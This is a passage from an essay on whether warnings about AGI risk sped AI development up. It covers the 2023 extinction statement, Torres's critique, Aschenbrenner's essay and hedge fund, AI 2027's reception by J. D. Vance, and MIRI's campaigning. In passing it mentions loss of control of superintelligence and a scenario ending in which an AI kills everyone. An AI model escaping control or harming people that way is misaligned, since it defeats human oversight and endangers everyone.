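These cases are only a rough guide to the years from 2000 to 2015. In 2010 hardly anyone with money took AGI seriously, so one endorsement could matter a great deal. By 2023 millions of people had seen from ChatGPT what AI could do, and investors and governments had plenty of reasons to want more of it. A warning might have drawn nobody into the field because the people likely to build AI were by then already doing so. But the later cases still show how people react when they hear that AI will be powerful and dangerous.

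### The extinction statement of 2023

The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. CNN (2023) named Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among them. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed too. All three companies went on training larger models. The statement can't have led the three men to start building AI, but it shows that publicly accepting the danger does little to commit anyone to stopping.

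Officials reacted by seeking rules for AI. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the statement. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) criticise him for treating the statement as the view of experts in general. Experts disagree about whether AGI would be a disaster and whether it is coming at all. Fisher and Severini think arguments about extinction draw attention away from the second question.

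Fisher and Severini worry about this partly because of competition. If enough powerful companies and states believe that AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to get there first, and their efforts may be what makes it happen. Fisher and Severini trace the point about competition to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, who argued in 1993 that there was so much to gain from superintelligent machines that people would do whatever it took to be first. His paper, which was well known among Singularity enthusiasts, described the race seven years before the Singularity Institute was founded. Fisher and Severini did not test their idea by looking at what companies or governments did after the statement. Guterres's response is evidence against it, at least for an official who does not run an AI laboratory.

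*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey of the public by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which 59 per cent agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36 per cent said that other problems such as climate change were more important, which was the most common objection.

Some critics thought the statement was useful to the companies whose leaders signed it. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that the industry talked about future disasters to distract lawmakers from present harms while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. If that was the plan, it did not work very well, since the Act still covers the use of AI in welfare decisions, hiring and policing, and adds duties for the makers of the most powerful models.

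### Torres's charge

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction, made a broader accusation in a June 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres argues that the people who warn about AGI popularised the idea, organised the conferences, funded the companies and sometimes founded them, and so have done more to speed it up than the enthusiasts who openly want it sooner.

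Torres's first example is Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI and in March 2023 signed its letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest systems for six months. But he had also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, contributing $25 million himself. Musk signed the same letter and announced xAI four months later. Torres's explanation is that clever people believe somebody is bound to build AGI and conclude that it might as well be them. Torres compares such people to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be made captain, and wants governments to stop taking their advice.

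Torres says that Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced Tallinn of the danger of AI. If so, they led to his investment in Anthropic, which is a clearer link than any between Yudkowsky's writing and OpenAI. But the same belief also made Tallinn a major donor to AI safety and a supporter of a pause. Without it, he might have invested in AI anyway, as many rich software engineers did.

The best reply to Torres is that warning about a danger and funding a company are different acts, usually done by different people. Tallinn's money would have been just as useful to Anthropic if he had never warned about extinction. Yudkowsky did help DeepMind, but by 2024 he was calling for governments to shut down the largest computing centres, and he was not asking to lead anything himself. People who helped to cause a danger can also be right about it, and they often know more about it than anyone else. In July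 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including some of Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Ignoring everyone who had helped to build AI would mean ignoring them too. Torres could fairly answer that signing the letter did not require any of them to stop building AI.

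### *Situational Awareness* and the investors

Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay, "Situational Awareness", was the later warning that most clearly attracted money. He argued that AGI could arrive within a few years and that governments, businesses and investors were underestimating it. He discussed the danger of losing control of superintelligence, but he was at least as worried that China would get it first. In September 2024 he opened an investment fund with the same name as the essay.

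The fund started with $100 million from technology investors, according to Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’*. The blogger kiankyars (2026), who went through the fund's official filings, found the main backers named on Aschenbrenner's website: Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Gross had just co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever, so at least one backer was already interested in AGI without Aschenbrenner's essay.

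Aschenbrenner had never managed money professionally. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that a year later he was running $1.5 billion. By the start of July 2026 the fund had grown to about $30 billion, and it had borrowed heavily to buy shares. When AI stocks fell that month, one of its lenders demanded repayment, and the fund had to sell about $20 billion of stock in 30 hours, much of it to a rival fund, Citadel, at a discount. That left about $8 billion. According to Buchwald (2026), in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*, the firm predicts on its site that AI will be the main driver of world market returns over the next decade. The fund's rise and fall do not settle whether that is right. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reported a new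 $400 million bet only a week after the fall. By November he was planning to rebuild the fund and borrow again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

Most of this money did not pay anyone to build AI. When Peter Thiel's firm bought new shares in DeepMind, the company received the money and hired researchers with it. When a fund buys existing shares on the stock market, the money goes to the seller, and the company gains only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. Aschenbrenner's public holdings were mostly existing shares. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he was betting mainly on electricity and computing power, through companies such as Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers. He also made some private investments, which are more likely to have funded new work.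 The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* mentions a stake in Anthropic and support for MatX, a startup designing AI chips.

The fund supports Alexander's view that investors pay more attention to AI's power than to its danger. But Aschenbrenner wanted them to hear about the power, and he gave them a way to profit from it. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that nobody would profit, because whoever built superintelligence would die along with everyone else. No investor is known to have started a fund after reading their book. The two audiences were different, so the comparison proves little, but it suggests that a warning attracts fewer investors if it offers nobody a way to profit.

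People in Washington also read the essay, though its effect there is harder to trace. In November 2024 the first recommendation of a commission that advises Congress on China was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison in June and predicted that the government would take over building AGI. The commission's members could easily have read him, but they had been worried about competition with China for years and might have made the recommendation anyway.

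### *AI 2027* and the vice president

*AI 2027* tells the story of an imaginary American company that automates its own research while China tries to catch up. It has two endings. In one, the Americans keep racing and the AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down, make the AI safe and survive, although a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

Kokotajlo described the scenario to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). A few days later the *Times* published Douthat's interview with J. D. Vance, the US vice president, who said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". The newsletter *Faster, Please!* quotes the passage, in which Vance imagined a world where no bank account was secure and hostile AI had disrupted communications in space, and said he was worried.

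Douthat then asked whether the government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Readers of the scenario disagreed about how to interpret his answer. One thought *AI 2027* had failed completely, since Vance still saw a pause mainly as something that might help China. Another thought it was an immense success for a single piece of writing, because a vice president had discussed a pause without dismissing it, even though Washington had usually focused on beating China in new technology for more than ten years. Zvi Mowshowitz was also impressed, and wrote in *AI #117* that Vance was "actually thinking about it for real".

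The second reader has the better argument, because Vance already favoured racing. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". So the scenario did not persuade him to race, and it may have made him slightly less sure. But after reading it he did not propose a law or a treaty, and he still cited China as a reason to race, though fear of China is what drives the Americans to disaster in the first ending.

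### Landau-Taylor's prediction

Ben Landau-Taylor expects governments to behave much worse than this. In *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, he predicts that if campaigners convince the US government, it will start a military AI programme. He thinks the campaigners would then be repeating the mistake they made with software entrepreneurs.

Landau-Taylor also says he saw the first mistake coming. In 2013 he asked two leading figures in the movement, one of them the head of MIRI at the time, why they expected a campaign to raise awareness to help when it might inspire people to speed up AI. By his account, both already knew the argument and agreed it was entirely plausible, but showed little interest in whether the benefits would outweigh the risk. The head of MIRI in 2013 was Luke Muehlhauser, who had publicly asked the year before whether all publicity was good publicity.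 That makes the story believable, although Landau-Taylor told it twelve years later in an essay attacking the movement. If it is accurate, MIRI's leaders had considered the danger two years before OpenAI began and went ahead without working out whether the benefits outweighed it. It is not evidence of what the Singularity Institute thought in 2010.

Landau-Taylor doubts that delay would help in any case. People who want a pause assume that society will be better prepared for AGI if it comes later. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so the government might be less able to handle AGI in ten years than it is now. He would rather repair the institutions, and he sees no good reason to think AGI is close. That last opinion looks less plausible now than it did in January 2025, but his prediction about the military doesn't depend on it, since a government that believes AGI is close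 has, if anything, more reason to want to get it first.

Founders and governments differ most in what they can do about a danger. An entrepreneur who was afraid of Google's AI in 2015 could not forbid it, so he could only campaign, pay for research or build a rival. A government can make rules, inspect companies and negotiate with other countries. Landau-Taylor also overgeneralises when he says that Washington always responds to a powerful new technology with a military programme. Since 2015 Congress has stopped the American drug regulator from considering trials that would make heritable changes to the genes of human embryos. He could reply that gene editing is not useful for winning wars.

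Europe has so far responded with regulation. The European Commission has hired outside specialists to help it judge the risk from powerful models, including METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the research group Epoch AI, whose contract covers "loss of control", according to The Irish Times (2026). But the leading laboratories are mostly American, so Europe has less to lose from regulation than the United States does. In Britain, the government that took office in 2024 emphasised economic growth more than catastrophic risk, though its technology secretary still called the possible loss of control over AI "catastrophic". By mid-2026 nearly 40 members of the US Congress, split almost evenly between the parties, had spoken publicly about AGI or losing control of AI, which few of them had done before. None of this is the military programme that Landau-Taylor predicted, but one could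 still follow, since politicians can discuss a danger for years before deciding what to do.

### Why MIRI turned to campaigning

When MIRI announced in January 2024 that it was turning to campaigning, it had already lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. The public had also pleasantly surprised MIRI. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was.

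MIRI thought its new plan was very unlikely to save anyone, but that every other plan was even less likely to. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. One member disagreed, and thought MIRI would achieve more by giving regulators and laboratories better scientific evidence of the danger.

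This plan answers part of Landau-Taylor's argument. In its communications strategy, MIRI says its goal is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. The Singularity Institute had told people that superintelligence was coming and that careful people should build it first, which gave careful listeners a reason to build it. A reader who accepts *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no such reason, because the book says that careful builders die too. MIRI has also suggested using the delay to find ways to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve the problem later. Landau-Taylor admits that this is the one plan for delay that explains how waiting would help.

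The weakness is that governments may accept only half of the message. An official who believes that superintelligence is possible, but not that it is uncontrollable, holds roughly the view Altman held in 2015. Reviewers found it hard to accept that superintelligence is uncontrollable. Chilson (2026) complained in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the magazine *Reason*, that Yudkowsky and Soares made an extraordinary claim and supported it with a string of thought experiments. Chilson rejected the danger without concluding that anyone should race to build superintelligence, but a general who read the book in the same way might draw that conclusion.

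### How few officials have heard the argument

The adviser who estimated that hardly any European policymakers had heard enough to hold an opinion thinks the main problem is that too few people are explaining the danger to officials, and that how to phrase the warning is secondary. The only policymaker who had ever mentioned *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to the adviser was Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs a group on AI in the British parliament and was probably sympathetic already. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* similarly estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Public attention may not last long enough to reach them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says that more than 30,000 people signed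 the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but that most people then moved on.

If these estimates are roughly right, Landau-Taylor's prediction has not yet been tested, because campaigners have not convinced governments of anything. The estimates are less reassuring about what will happen if campaigners succeed. The Singularity Institute also had a tiny audience, but it had a large effect on DeepMind because that audience included Peter Thiel. *AI 2027* could likewise have a large effect if a vice president has read it, even if most officials have not.

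People whom a warning deters from building AI are also much harder to find than people it attracts. Aschenbrenner's backers appear on his website, and Musk explained his reasons for founding OpenAI to a jury. A student who reads Yudkowsky and Soares's book and decides not to apply to an AI laboratory leaves no record. The same was true of anyone who heard the Singularity Institute's warnings before 2015 and chose a different career. Lists of the founders and investors who heard a warning, from either period, will therefore make it look more harmful than it was.
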